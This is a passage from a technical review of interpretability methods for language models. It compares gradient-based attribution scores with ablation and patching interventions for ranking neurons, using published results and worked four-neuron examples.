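In the Inception experiment, conductance correlated less closely with ablation (0.79) than gradient times activation did (0.92). But conductance did better when Dhamdhere and colleagues used each score to pick filters for telling image classes apart. Across four sets of five classes, a classifier using five filters reached 69% accuracy with conductance and 57% with gradient times activation. This is an early sign that predicting ablation effects and finding task-related units are different goals, although a filter can be characteristic of a class without causing the model's answer. Conductance still picked out some filters shared by images with different labels, including one that responded to glare and another that responded to red regions.

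Integrating gradients along a path doesn't always make much difference. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used scores to predict the effect of ablating a tenth of a layer's neurons. In the first layer, the mean error was 457.9 for the path method and 457.3 for the gradient times the difference from the reference. They warned that the two methods may not perform so similarly elsewhere, because the simpler score is vulnerable to saturation.

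### Relevance patching

*Relevance patching*, or RelP, deals with saturation by changing the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a *propagation coefficient* $\rho_n$:

$$\text{RelP}_n = (a_n - a'_n)\,\rho_n$$

RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it treats certain parts of the computation as constants, so that the rest becomes linear or nearly so. It requires one backward pass, as an ordinary gradient does.

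The rule for normalisation shows why this can help. Before each block, a transformer divides the residual-stream vector by a measure of its length, so doubling the vector doesn't change the result. Multiplying each coordinate by its gradient and adding the products therefore gives the vector a total score of essentially zero, even though the block depends on it completely. RelP holds the length constant, which makes the output proportional to the input, so the total score no longer vanishes.

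Gated MLP blocks need a different correction. Suppose a neuron reads two values from the stream, 3 and 4, and ignore the smooth gate function, which RelP treats as a constant multiplier. The neuron's output is their product, 12. Ordinary gradient times input assigns 12 to the route through each value, so the total is 24, twice the output. RelP halves the gradient at each such product, and Arora and colleagues show that completeness then holds without integration.

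RelP is no longer a Taylor estimate of an ablation in the original model, so it needs empirical support. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. Activation patching writes the activations from a counterfactual prompt into the original run and measures the result. The table gives the correlation with activation patching for the outputs of MLP blocks.

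| Model | Ordinary gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |

The improvement is very large in some models and small in Gemma2-2B, where the ordinary gradient already worked well. The largest model, Qwen2-7B, has the weakest RelP result, so the high correlations may not carry over to bigger models. These figures are also for the summed outputs of whole blocks, not for single neurons. Arora and colleagues found that, for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP identified better sets of neurons than integrated gradients did, whether the reference was a counterfactual prompt or zero.

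Treating terms as constants has drawbacks. Arora and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed, so their scores omit any effect a neuron has on the answer by changing which tokens an attention head attends to. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not fix the attention weights in their own experiments, and they acknowledge that their method requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture.

### Do gradient scores ignore the task?

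Gradient scores depend on the task, even if gradient methods find generically important neurons, as Liu and colleagues claim. The task metric $m$ appears in every formula above, so replacing the metric for verb agreement with the one for refusal changes $\partial m / \partial r$, and with it the score of every neuron.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence of how strong this dependence is. On a task that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, 97% of neurons had estimated gradients of opposite sign for the answers "yes" and "no", mostly because the probabilities of the two answers must add up to nearly 1. A more informative test used the gradients of selected neurons to predict the right answer. Changing the instructions or examples in the prompt had almost no effect on how well this worked, but changing the answer tokens made the neurons much less useful, which suggests that they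 were tied too closely to the metric.

Generic neurons also get into gradient rankings in other ways. A neuron with a long output vector tends to have a larger gradient for every metric. More importantly, gradient times activation compares each neuron's activation with zero, so a neuron with a large activation on every prompt can score high on many tasks with only a moderate gradient. Using its activation on a counterfactual prompt as the baseline instead would bring its score close to zero.

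When Arora and colleagues traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using RelP with a zero reference, the same twelve neurons, each in a different layer, appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. They judged that these neurons were always active and uninformative about any particular task, so they removed them by hand. The metric, the sum of the five highest logits, probably contributed because it gave full credit to a neuron that raised all five equally. A logit difference would not have done so. Appearing in the circuits for every dataset doesn't prove that the twelve neurons are generically important. Showing that would require ablating them on several tasks.

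A high gradient score for a generic neuron may be correct, since an actual zero ablation might also rank it highly. Gradient scores tend to favor generic neurons largely because of the reference value and the metric, and one can change both while still using gradients.

Saturation can make a gradient score miss a generic neuron. Neuron 7003 of Llama-7B writes an enormous value through its super weight, and this value dominates the vector length by which the next normalisation divides. Slightly reducing the neuron's activation would therefore change the input to later layers very little, while removing it changes a great deal. Gradient times activation would probably understate the importance of this neuron, even though the whole model depends on it.

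## What intervention scores measure

An intervention score comes from changing a neuron's activation and running the model again. If the neuron's activation is $a$ and the researcher overwrites it with $v$, the score is the drop in the task metric:

$$E_n = m(a) - m(v)$$

An intervention score measures the effect directly instead of estimating it with a linear approximation, so curvature and saturation cause no error. But the experimenter has to choose $v$, and the score measures a different causal effect for each choice.

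### What replaces the activation

The imaginary neuron's activation is 12 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 10 otherwise. The table shows what five common interventions do to it on a plural prompt, in a task where half the prompts are plural.

| Intervention | What replaces the activation | New value | What the neuron is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | Its absence |
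| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of prompts | 11 | Its usual level |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least damage on the task | Probably near 11 | Its best fixed level |
| Resampling | Its value on a randomly chosen prompt | 10 or 12 | Its value on another prompt |
| Activation patching | Its value on a counterfactual prompt | 10 | Its value on one particular prompt |

Only zero ablation measures the effect of removing the neuron, because a neuron with an activation of zero writes nothing to the residual stream. Resampling and activation patching measure the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its value on another prompt. Mean and optimal ablation keep a typical contribution from the neuron but stop it from varying.

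*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an activation into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation over some reference prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is the difference from that average on prompt $x$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. If a neuron's activation is 10 on every prompt, then $\delta(x)$ is always zero, and zero ablation is the only method in the table that can detect the neuron's importance.

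*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes a similar distinction for an idealised model, in which patching moves a contrast and ablation removes a level. Patching a neuron can therefore change the answer even if the model does not need that neuron. Ablating a neuron that carries relevant information can also have no effect, because another neuron carries the same information.

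Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from a different question: how well could the model do the task without any information from this component? They require a replacement that does not depend on the current prompt. Zero, mean and resampled values all qualify. A value from a counterfactual prompt does not, because that prompt shares most of its words with the original and its activation may still carry useful information. Among the replacements that qualify, they choose the constant

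$$a^* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_v(x), M(x))\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_v(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $v$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. No other replacement that qualifies can do less damage on average. Resampling, for instance, uses a different value each time, so its expected damage is an average over many constants, and the best constant is at least as good as that average. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

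Intervention scores depend heavily on the choice of method. Li and Janson compared methods on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. The methods also ranked components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual patching was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and only 0.59 for zero ablation.

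### When zero ablation and resampling disagree

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and picked the 12 MLP neurons whose removal seemed to matter most. Zeroing all 12 lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the difference by 24%. These results meet the usual standards for calling the neurons causal for knowing capitals.

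Yavuz then gave the same neurons their values from other capital questions, and the metric hardly changed. Mean ablation had almost no effect either. The neurons' activations were nearly constant, with a median size of 2.53 and a median deviation from their average of only 0.12. The model depends on these neurons' output, but there is no sign that they carry information about which city is correct. Neuron 692 in layer 14 was the strongest for all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

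Resampling from other questions provided information that the random control could not, but it doesn't prove that the 12 neurons are generically important. Every question was about capitals and had the same format.

### Testing attributions against exhaustive interventions

If interventions disagree this much, an attribution score could estimate one of them well and another badly. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested this in flyvis, a model of fruit-fly vision small enough to intervene on every connection class. The model takes its wiring from a *connectome*, a map of the connections between nerve cells, and its developers trained it to estimate motion in video. It has about 45,000 simulated neurons of 64 types. All the connections from one type to another form a class, scaled by a single number, and there are 604 classes.

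Dhawan studied two behaviours in ten trained versions of the model: detecting the direction of a moving striped pattern, and a reversed response to a pattern whose contrast flips as it moves. For each version and behaviour, Dhawan replaced the signal of each of the 604 connection classes, one at a time, and measured how much of the behaviour disappeared. The replacement was zero, the connection's average signal on other movies, or its signal during the other behaviour. On average, only five to seven of the top 20 connections stayed in the top 20 under all three replacements.

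Dhawan then compared these measurements with two gradient-based scores, attribution patching and integrated gradients. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the measured effects, averaged over the two behaviours.

| Replacement assumed by the score | Replacement actually used | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Average on other movies | Average on other movies | 0.87 | 0.48 |
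| Zero | Average on other movies | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Other behaviour | Other behaviour | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Zero | Other behaviour | 0.12 | 0.08 |

A mismatch almost eliminated the agreement. Among the most important connections, the correlation for attribution patching with the average replacement was 0.78 when matched and 0.13 when mismatched, so the drop was not just noise among unimportant connections.

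Finding the top connections was less demanding. Dhawan measured this with AUROC, the chance that a connection from the true top 20 outscores one from outside it. For attribution patching with the average replacement, AUROC was 0.970 when matched and 0.933 when mismatched. But with 604 candidates, even a high AUROC allows many errors at the top. The matched score's top 20 included about 13 of the true top 20, and the mismatched score's included about 10.

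Integrated gradients probably did worse because its path changed all 604 connections together, while the interventions changed one at a time.

The study concerns connections in a small vision model, not neurons in language models, so its numbers don't predict how much a ranking for Qwen or Llama would change. The reversed response was also very weak in several versions of the model, which makes those measurements less reliable. Still, the study gives good reason to compare a score with the intervention it was designed to estimate before concluding the score is wrong.

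Dhawan also found that mean ablation can mislead, because an average taken over the same movie still contains information about that movie's motion. With such averages, a search found sets of about four or five connections that seemed sufficient for the behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. Only three of those sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output, so in the other 13 the information must have come from the averages.

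### Unnatural activations

Some of the damage from an intervention may come from the replacement value rather than the loss of the original one. Li and Janson call these effects *spoofing* and *deletion*. Deletion removes information the model was using. Spoofing gives later layers misleading information, which may fit a different prompt or conflict with the rest of the residual stream. The model was not trained on such conflicts, so it can behave erratically.

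Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing. By this standard, spoofing accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation on the median component. This standard is reasonable for measuring the information a component carries, but it hides the generic importance of a neuron whose activation never varies. For example, the super weight of neuron 7003 in Llama-7B produces the same enormous value on every prompt, so the neuron would probably look unimportant under optimal ablation at the token position where that value appears.

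Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the replacements on one scale. With $a$ for the activation on the current prompt and $a'$ for its value on the counterfactual prompt, the *dose* of a replacement $v$ is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

The dose is +1 if the activation stays as it is, −1 if it takes the counterfactual value, and 0 if it lands halfway between the two. For the imaginary neuron on a plural prompt, $a$ is 12 and $a'$ is 10, so zero ablation has a dose of −11. Zero ablation moves the activation in the same direction as patching but six times as far.

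On a singular prompt, the two values are swapped and zero ablation has a dose of +11. Patching would raise the activation from 10 to 12, while zeroing lowers it, away from the plural value. If later layers respond in proportion, zeroing the neuron raises the model's confidence in the right answer on singular prompts and lowers it on plural ones. Averaging over both kinds of prompt would then hide most of the effect.

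To control for unnatural values, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares an ablation in a vision model with a perturbation of the same size at the same place. This is a stricter control than ablating random neurons. Random neurons often have small activations, so zeroing them changes the residual stream much less than zeroing the top neurons does.

Intervention scores also depend on where the intervention is applied. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive way of zeroing attention heads in GPT-2 Small with a corrected one that acts before the output projection. The effects from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. Location matters for MLP neurons too, because each coordinate after the output projection mixes many neurons.

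### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later components can compensate for the change. In the best-known example, three attention heads in GPT-2 Small, called name movers, help to produce the correct name in indirect object identification. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss, and their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

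Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads by measuring each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then ranking the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94. Ordinary single-head ablation scored 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance, and the best gradient score from the intact model reached 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that damaged the model about as much, the AUROC fell to 0.40. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

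They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component in the intact model, because both can have the same activation, the same gradient and an ablation effect of zero. No score that uses only those three quantities can tell them apart, whether it comes from gradients or interventions.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that most compensation involves anything waking up. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right answer. Some later components pushed against the right answer even in the intact model. As Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the signal from the main neurons, this opposition shrank and eventually turned into support. Within the normal range of activations, the contribution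 of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call *counterweights*. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the effects at two intermediate doses fairly well. On this account, part of what looks like repair after an ablation is the removal of opposition that existed before it.

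A signed score can detect a counterweight, which has a negative effect in the intact model because it opposes the right answer, but not a dormant backup, which has no effect there. However, the evidence for counterweights comes from a single task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their output vectors favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The 52 counterweights therefore can't be used to estimate how common such neurons are in general.

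### Neurons that can replace one another

Even when an effect is real and specific, neurons other than the chosen ones may be able to produce it. Yavuz tested this in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B with two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched them with their activations from a simpler question about the intermediate step. In this example, the simpler question was who the main character is, and the aim was to make the model answer "Simba".

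Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Preference switched to the intermediate step | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answer began with the intermediate step | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Preference switched by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest subset that switched it | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
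| Switched questions with two separate subsets that each worked | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Patching the full group was rarely necessary to change the preference. In 17 of the 28 switched questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. The subsets were not backing each other up, because then patching only one would have left the answer unchanged. Two attribution methods could therefore select entirely different neurons and both pass the same causal test, so low overlap between their rankings doesn't show that one of them is wrong.

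Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a starting logit difference below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger difference. This is not surprising, since a small difference is easier to reverse. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data.

Unlike the neurons for capital questions, these groups were sensitive to the content of the question. Patching them on their own question typically lowered the metric by 152–189% of its starting value. When Yavuz patched the same neurons on other questions, with activations from the matching simpler question, the metric typically dropped by only 9–18%. But activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the metric by 85–92%. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer rather than transferring "Simba" from one prompt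 to the other.

The models were small, and the results apply only to the 12 neurons Yavuz selected for each question and only at the last token. A search over all neurons might find more alternatives.

### The score in perturbation probing

Perturbation probing, the method of Liu and colleagues, also compares a neuron's activations on two prompts, but its score does not involve an intervention. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", with the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Tokyo" as the task metric. Let $d$ be the unembedding vector for "Paris" minus the one for "Tokyo". The score is

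$$I_n = (d \cdot w_n)\,(a'_n - a_n)$$

where $a_n$ and $a'_n$ are the neuron's activations on the France and Japan prompts. The first factor is the neuron's direct weight on the metric, and it stands where attribution patching has a gradient. The second factor is the change in activation.

Suppose the neuron's direct weight is 0.05, and its activation is 6 for France and 2 for Japan. The score is $0.05 \times (2 - 6) = -0.2$, so the neuron's direct contribution to "Paris" falls by 0.2 when the prompt changes from France to Japan. The score is zero if the activation does not change or the direct weight is zero.

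When Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by the activation change alone, ablating 50 had less effect than ablating 10, because some of the extra neurons pushed in the opposite direction. To combine several prompt pairs, they rank neurons by the root mean square of their scores across the pairs. The root mean square discards the sign of the score, but the direct weight still gives the direction in which each neuron pushes.

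The score measures only a neuron's direct effect on the logits, not its effect on later attention or MLP blocks. It would therefore miss neurons like the ten at the subject noun in Pythia-1b, which affect the verb only through attention. The direct weight also fails in Gemma models, which rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. For those models, Liu and colleagues replace the weight with a slope they measure by slightly raising and lowering the activation.

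A high score is therefore only a reason to test a neuron. Liu and colleagues do this by ablation, setting the neuron's output weights to zero. Ablation measures the effect of removing the neuron, which the score doesn't capture because it compares two prompts with the neuron in place.

They applied the method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. In six of them, ablating the top 50 neurons had no effect:

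- recalling facts
- doing arithmetic
- choosing between English and Chinese
- starting to reason step by step
- calling a tool
- writing code

Ablation did lower the metric for the remaining two behaviours, refusal and the response to false premises. Larger interventions on some of the other six had little more effect. Ablating 200 neurons for factual recall reduced the number of correct answers by at most one out of 16, and amplifying the arithmetic neurons did not change the model's behaviour. These follow-up tests measured the model's output, so they could have missed a fall in the logit difference too small to change an answer.

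Liu and colleagues explain that the neurons' activations changed strongly with the prompt, but their outputs contributed little to the metric. A ranking always has a top 50, even when all the scores are too small to matter. Compensation by later layers is a less likely explanation, at least for factual recall, because all 50 neurons were in the last two of the model's 36 layers. These behaviours may simply depend mostly on attention.

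They also propose a general rule that the method finds causal neurons when later training has taught the model to oppose a habit from its initial training and MLP neurons carry most of that opposition. Refusal and the response to false premises fit the rule, but two positive cases are weak support for it. The result for code also depended on the model. In SmolLM3-3B, another small model, ablating the top neurons for writing code made the model produce more code.

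## Why the two kinds of score rank neurons differently

A gradient score and an intervention score can disagree because gradients only estimate an effect that an intervention measures. The two scores may also compare the neuron with different reference values, count different routes through the network or combine prompts differently. Published comparisons often change several of these at once. An invented example with four neurons separates the two most important causes, the reference value and curvature.

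### Four neurons

| Neuron | Activation on the original prompt | Activation on the counterfactual prompt | Gradient on the original prompt | Drop in the metric when set to zero | Affects other tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| T | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | No |
| S | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.5 | No |

G is a generic neuron, while T, D and S matter only to this task. For G, T and D, the metric changes linearly with activation, so the gradient predicts the effect of any change exactly. S is saturated. The metric rises by 0.725 for each unit of S's activation up to 2, and by only 0.05 per unit after that. Lowering S's activation from 3 to 0 reduces the metric by 0.05 + 1.45 = 1.5, but the slope at 3 predicts a reduction of only 0.15.

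Attribution patching, Nanda's approximation to activation patching, multiplies the gradient by the difference between the activations on the two prompts:

$$\text{AtP}_n = (a_n - a'_n)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n}$$

Attribution patching is gradient times activation with the counterfactual activation, instead of zero, as the reference. Nanda estimated that it would be about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for all the attention heads in GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt.

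The four neurons get these scores:

| Score | G | T | D | S | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.15 | G, D, T, S |
| Zero ablation | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | G, S, D, T |
| Activation patching | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | S, T, then G and D tied |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.15 | T, S, then G and D tied |

Zero ablation, an intervention, ranks the generic neuron first, while attribution patching, a gradient method, gives it a score of zero. So the way the two kinds of score work doesn't guarantee that gradient methods find generic neurons and interventions find task-specific ones. That pattern might still hold in real models, depending on which methods people use and what the neurons are like.

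How G ranks against T depends on the reference value. G scores 2.0 against a zero reference but 0 against the counterfactual prompt, with either gradients or interventions. Because of curvature, S scores higher than T under both interventions but lower under both gradient scores. Averaging gradients along a path would reduce the error for S, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes.

Which ranking looks better depends on the final test. In the same example, suppose a researcher sets the top two neurons from each ranking to zero and the effects add. The top pair from gradient times activation, G and D, lowers the metric by 3.2, while the top pair from attribution patching, T and S, lowers it by 2.5. The ranking that includes the generic neuron would therefore score better in a test on this task alone, even though ablating T and S does not affect any other task.

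### Contrast is not specificity

Contrastive scores can miss task-specific neurons. D serves only this task, but it scores zero under both kinds of patching.

Neurons like D are a predictable result of how researchers choose prompts. When GPT-2 Small does indirect object identification, Nanda expects it to run many circuits besides the one that picks the right name, such as circuits that detect that the text is English, that the next word should be a name, or that the sentence calls for an indirect object. Two prompts that differ only in their names activate all of these equally, so their effects cancel when the prompts are compared. Researchers choose such prompts deliberately, to isolate how the model picks the right name. As a result, a contrastive score is zero both for detecting English, which is useful everywhere, and for recognising the grammar of an indirect object, which is a large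 part of this particular task.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A generic neuron with a gradient of 0.4 and an activation of 5 on the original prompt and 2 on the counterfactual would score 1.2, more than T. A neuron that responds to word frequency might behave this way, since replacing one name with another changes the frequency.

A different counterfactual prompt can give D a nonzero score. If D is inactive on an unrelated piece of text and G is still at 5, attribution patching with that text as the reference gives D a score of 1.2 and G a score of zero. However, an unrelated text differs from the original in many ways at once, so patching one activation from it may disrupt features that the rest of the computation relies on, making the effect harder to interpret.

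Even counterfactuals chosen for the same purpose can select different neurons. Liu and colleagues altered harmful prompts for Qwen3-4B in three ways: scrambling letters in key words ("metahmphetamine"), substituting topic-matched prompts, and blanking out the key words. Any two of the resulting top-50 lists shared 31 to 36 neurons. The model and the behaviour were the same, so about a third of each list depended on the alteration. They acknowledge that their choice of alteration is a rule of thumb and that there is no theory of which is best.

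### Two separate choices

The four scores fit in a table with one choice along each side:

| | Reference is zero | Reference is the counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient** | Gradient times activation (G first) | Attribution patching (T first) |
| **Intervention** | Zero ablation (G first) | Activation patching (S first) |

Integrated gradients and relevance patching belong in the top row, and their column depends on the reference. Mean ablation is an intervention that falls between the columns, because D gets a positive score only if the average includes other tasks on which D is inactive.

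The scores of G and D change between columns, and the score of S changes between rows. Gradient times activation and activation patching differ in both row and column, so comparing them can't show whether the gradient or the reference is responsible for a difference in scores.

This problem affects Liu and colleagues' evidence for their claim. They compared perturbation probing, which is contrastive, with the plain gradient, gradient times activation and integrated gradients. The plain gradient and gradient times activation do not use a counterfactual prompt. Liu and colleagues did not include attribution patching, which would have been the obvious control because it uses gradients and the same pair of prompts.

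No general rule converts a score in one column into a score in the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves, for an idealised model, that neither the patching effect nor the ablation effect bounds the other. Simple arithmetic shows the same thing. Zeroing D lowers the metric by 1.2, while patching it has no effect. Zeroing a neuron with a gradient of 0.4 and activations of 0.5 and −3 lowers the metric by only 0.2, while patching it lowers the metric by 1.4.

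### Direct and indirect paths

Two scores with the same reference can still disagree if they count different routes from the neuron to the logits. Kramár and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over all the possible routes, or paths:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n} = \sum_{s} \left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n}\right)_{s}$$

Each $s$ is a set of later layers that the signal passes through. The empty set is the *direct path*, and every other set is an *indirect path*. A neuron with three layers after it has eight paths, one direct and seven indirect, and a neuron with ten layers after it has 1,024.

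Ablation, patching and ordinary gradients all reflect a neuron's total effect on the metric, which includes both its direct effect and its effects through later layers. Some other scores cover only the direct effect, and can rank neurons very differently. Suppose a neuron directly adds 1.0 to the metric, but a later layer subtracts 0.9 in response. The neuron's total effect is only 0.1, so it ranks high by direct effect and low by total effect.

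Kramár and colleagues point out that the direct effect is easy to compute for every neuron without a method like attribution patching. But it misses neurons that act only through other components, while the total effect understates a neuron's importance when later layers compensate for its removal. Both generic and task-specific neurons can act directly or through other components, so neither measure inherently favours one kind.

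### Perturbation probing as a gradient score

Perturbation probing and attribution patching are also closely connected through the direct path. The following analysis is based on the two formulas, and Liu and colleagues do not make this claim.

Take a neuron at the last token position, with $K$ blocks after its own. Each of those blocks reads the residual stream and adds its output back in. If $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of block $k$'s output with respect to its input, a small change in the stream before the block becomes that change multiplied by $I + J_k$ after it. Let $\tilde d$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the final residual stream. The chain rule gives

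$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n} = \tilde d^{\top}(I+J_K)\cdots(I+J_2)(I+J_1)\,w_n$$

where $w_n$ is the neuron's output vector. (This version leaves out signals that travel by way of other token positions, but for a neuron at the last position there are none, because a language model's attention only looks backwards.) Multiplying out the brackets gives the sum over paths:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n} = \tilde d\cdot w_n + \sum_k \tilde d^{\top}J_k w_n + \dots$$

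The term $\tilde d \cdot w_n$ is the direct path, and the remaining terms go through at least one later block. Discard them, multiply by the change in activation, and the result is

$$(a'_n - a_n)\,(\tilde d\cdot w_n)$$

The score in perturbation probing is $(a'_n - a_n)(d\cdot w_n)$, where $d$ is the difference between the unembedding vectors of the answer tokens. The only discrepancy, between $d$ and $\tilde d$, comes from the final normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a measure of its length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The division scales every neuron's score by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking on a single prompt, but it does change how much each prompt counts in an average. The exact gradient also corrects for the neuron's slight effect on the length of the stream.

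Apart from the final normalisation, perturbation probing is therefore attribution patching with only the direct path kept. Its sign is reversed because it gives the change in the metric instead of the drop. The gradient along the direct path is a product of weights, so the method needs no backward pass but still belongs in the top row of the two-by-two table. This means its task-specific results more likely come from the counterfactual prompt and the restriction to the direct path than from avoiding gradients.

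The restriction prevents saturation in later blocks from distorting the estimate of the direct effect, because the direct path is linear before normalisation. However, it also leaves out indirect effects. If T's gradient of 0.5 consists of 0.2 from the direct path and 0.3 from indirect paths, the magnitude of its score falls from 1.0 to 0.4.

Liu and colleagues used the direct weights alone to predict how far zeroing the top refusal neurons would shift the final stream in the direction $d$, then zeroed the neurons and measured the shift. For 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, the average predicted shift was −38.5 and the measured shift was −37.9. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured shift was 11% larger than predicted for 50 neurons and 37% larger for 1,000. Indirect paths probably account for at least part of that excess.

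The Qwen result shows that the approximation works for the neurons the method selects, but not whether it works for the neurons the method misses. The 50 neurons were selected for their large direct weights, and all of them were in the last seven of the model's 36 layers, where few later blocks remain to respond. Indirect paths could still matter for other neurons in Qwen3-4B.

For Gemma models, Liu and colleagues replace the direct weight with a measured slope, where $\epsilon$ is a small change in the activation:

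$$\frac{m(a_n+\epsilon)-m(a_n-\epsilon)}{2\epsilon}$$

This is a finite-difference estimate of the gradient. If the later blocks respond normally to the change, the estimate includes the indirect paths too. In that case, the corrected method is full attribution patching, except that it measures the slope by running the model instead of computing it with a backward pass. It also takes much more compute, because every neuron needs its own pair of forward passes.

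### Signs and averages

Rankings normally combine scores from many prompts, and the method of combining them can change the order. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Its average score is 0, but the average of its absolute scores is 1.

Any fixed preference for one answer produces this pattern. Nanda found that a constant bias in GPT-2 Small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of a typical logit difference of 3. The bias helps when "John" is the right answer and hurts when "Mary" is, so it cancels out in a signed average over a balanced set of prompts. An absolute average would still count it in full.

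Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each pair of prompts before averaging. They measured how much the true effects cancel with the ratio

$$1-\frac{\left|\sum_x E_n(x)\right|}{\sum_x \left|E_n(x)\right|}$$

where $E_n(x)$ is the effect of patching neuron $n$ on prompt pair $x$. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. They saw frequent cancellation across prompts for indirect object identification, and worried that errors in the estimates could make an important component's average look close to zero.

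Perturbation probing uses the root mean square, which gives extra weight to rare, large scores. A neuron that scores 4 on one of 16 prompts and 0 on the rest has a mean absolute score of 0.25 and a root mean square of 1. A neuron that scores 0.8 on every prompt gets 0.8 by both measures, so the two measures rank these neurons in opposite orders. If the researcher wants neurons that matter throughout the task, the second neuron is the better choice. If the behaviour has several separate causes, such as different neurons for different names, the root mean square is more likely to rank those neurons highly.

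Discarding the sign also mixes neurons that support the right answer with neurons that oppose it, so their ablation effects partly cancel. Keeping the sign of a contrastive score does not always solve this, because the score's sign may differ from that of the ablation effect. For example, suppose a neuron has a direct weight of 0.5 and activations of 1 on the original prompt and 3 on the counterfactual. Patching in the counterfactual activation raises the metric by 1.0, while setting the activation to zero lowers it by 0.5.

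### Neurons that depend on each other

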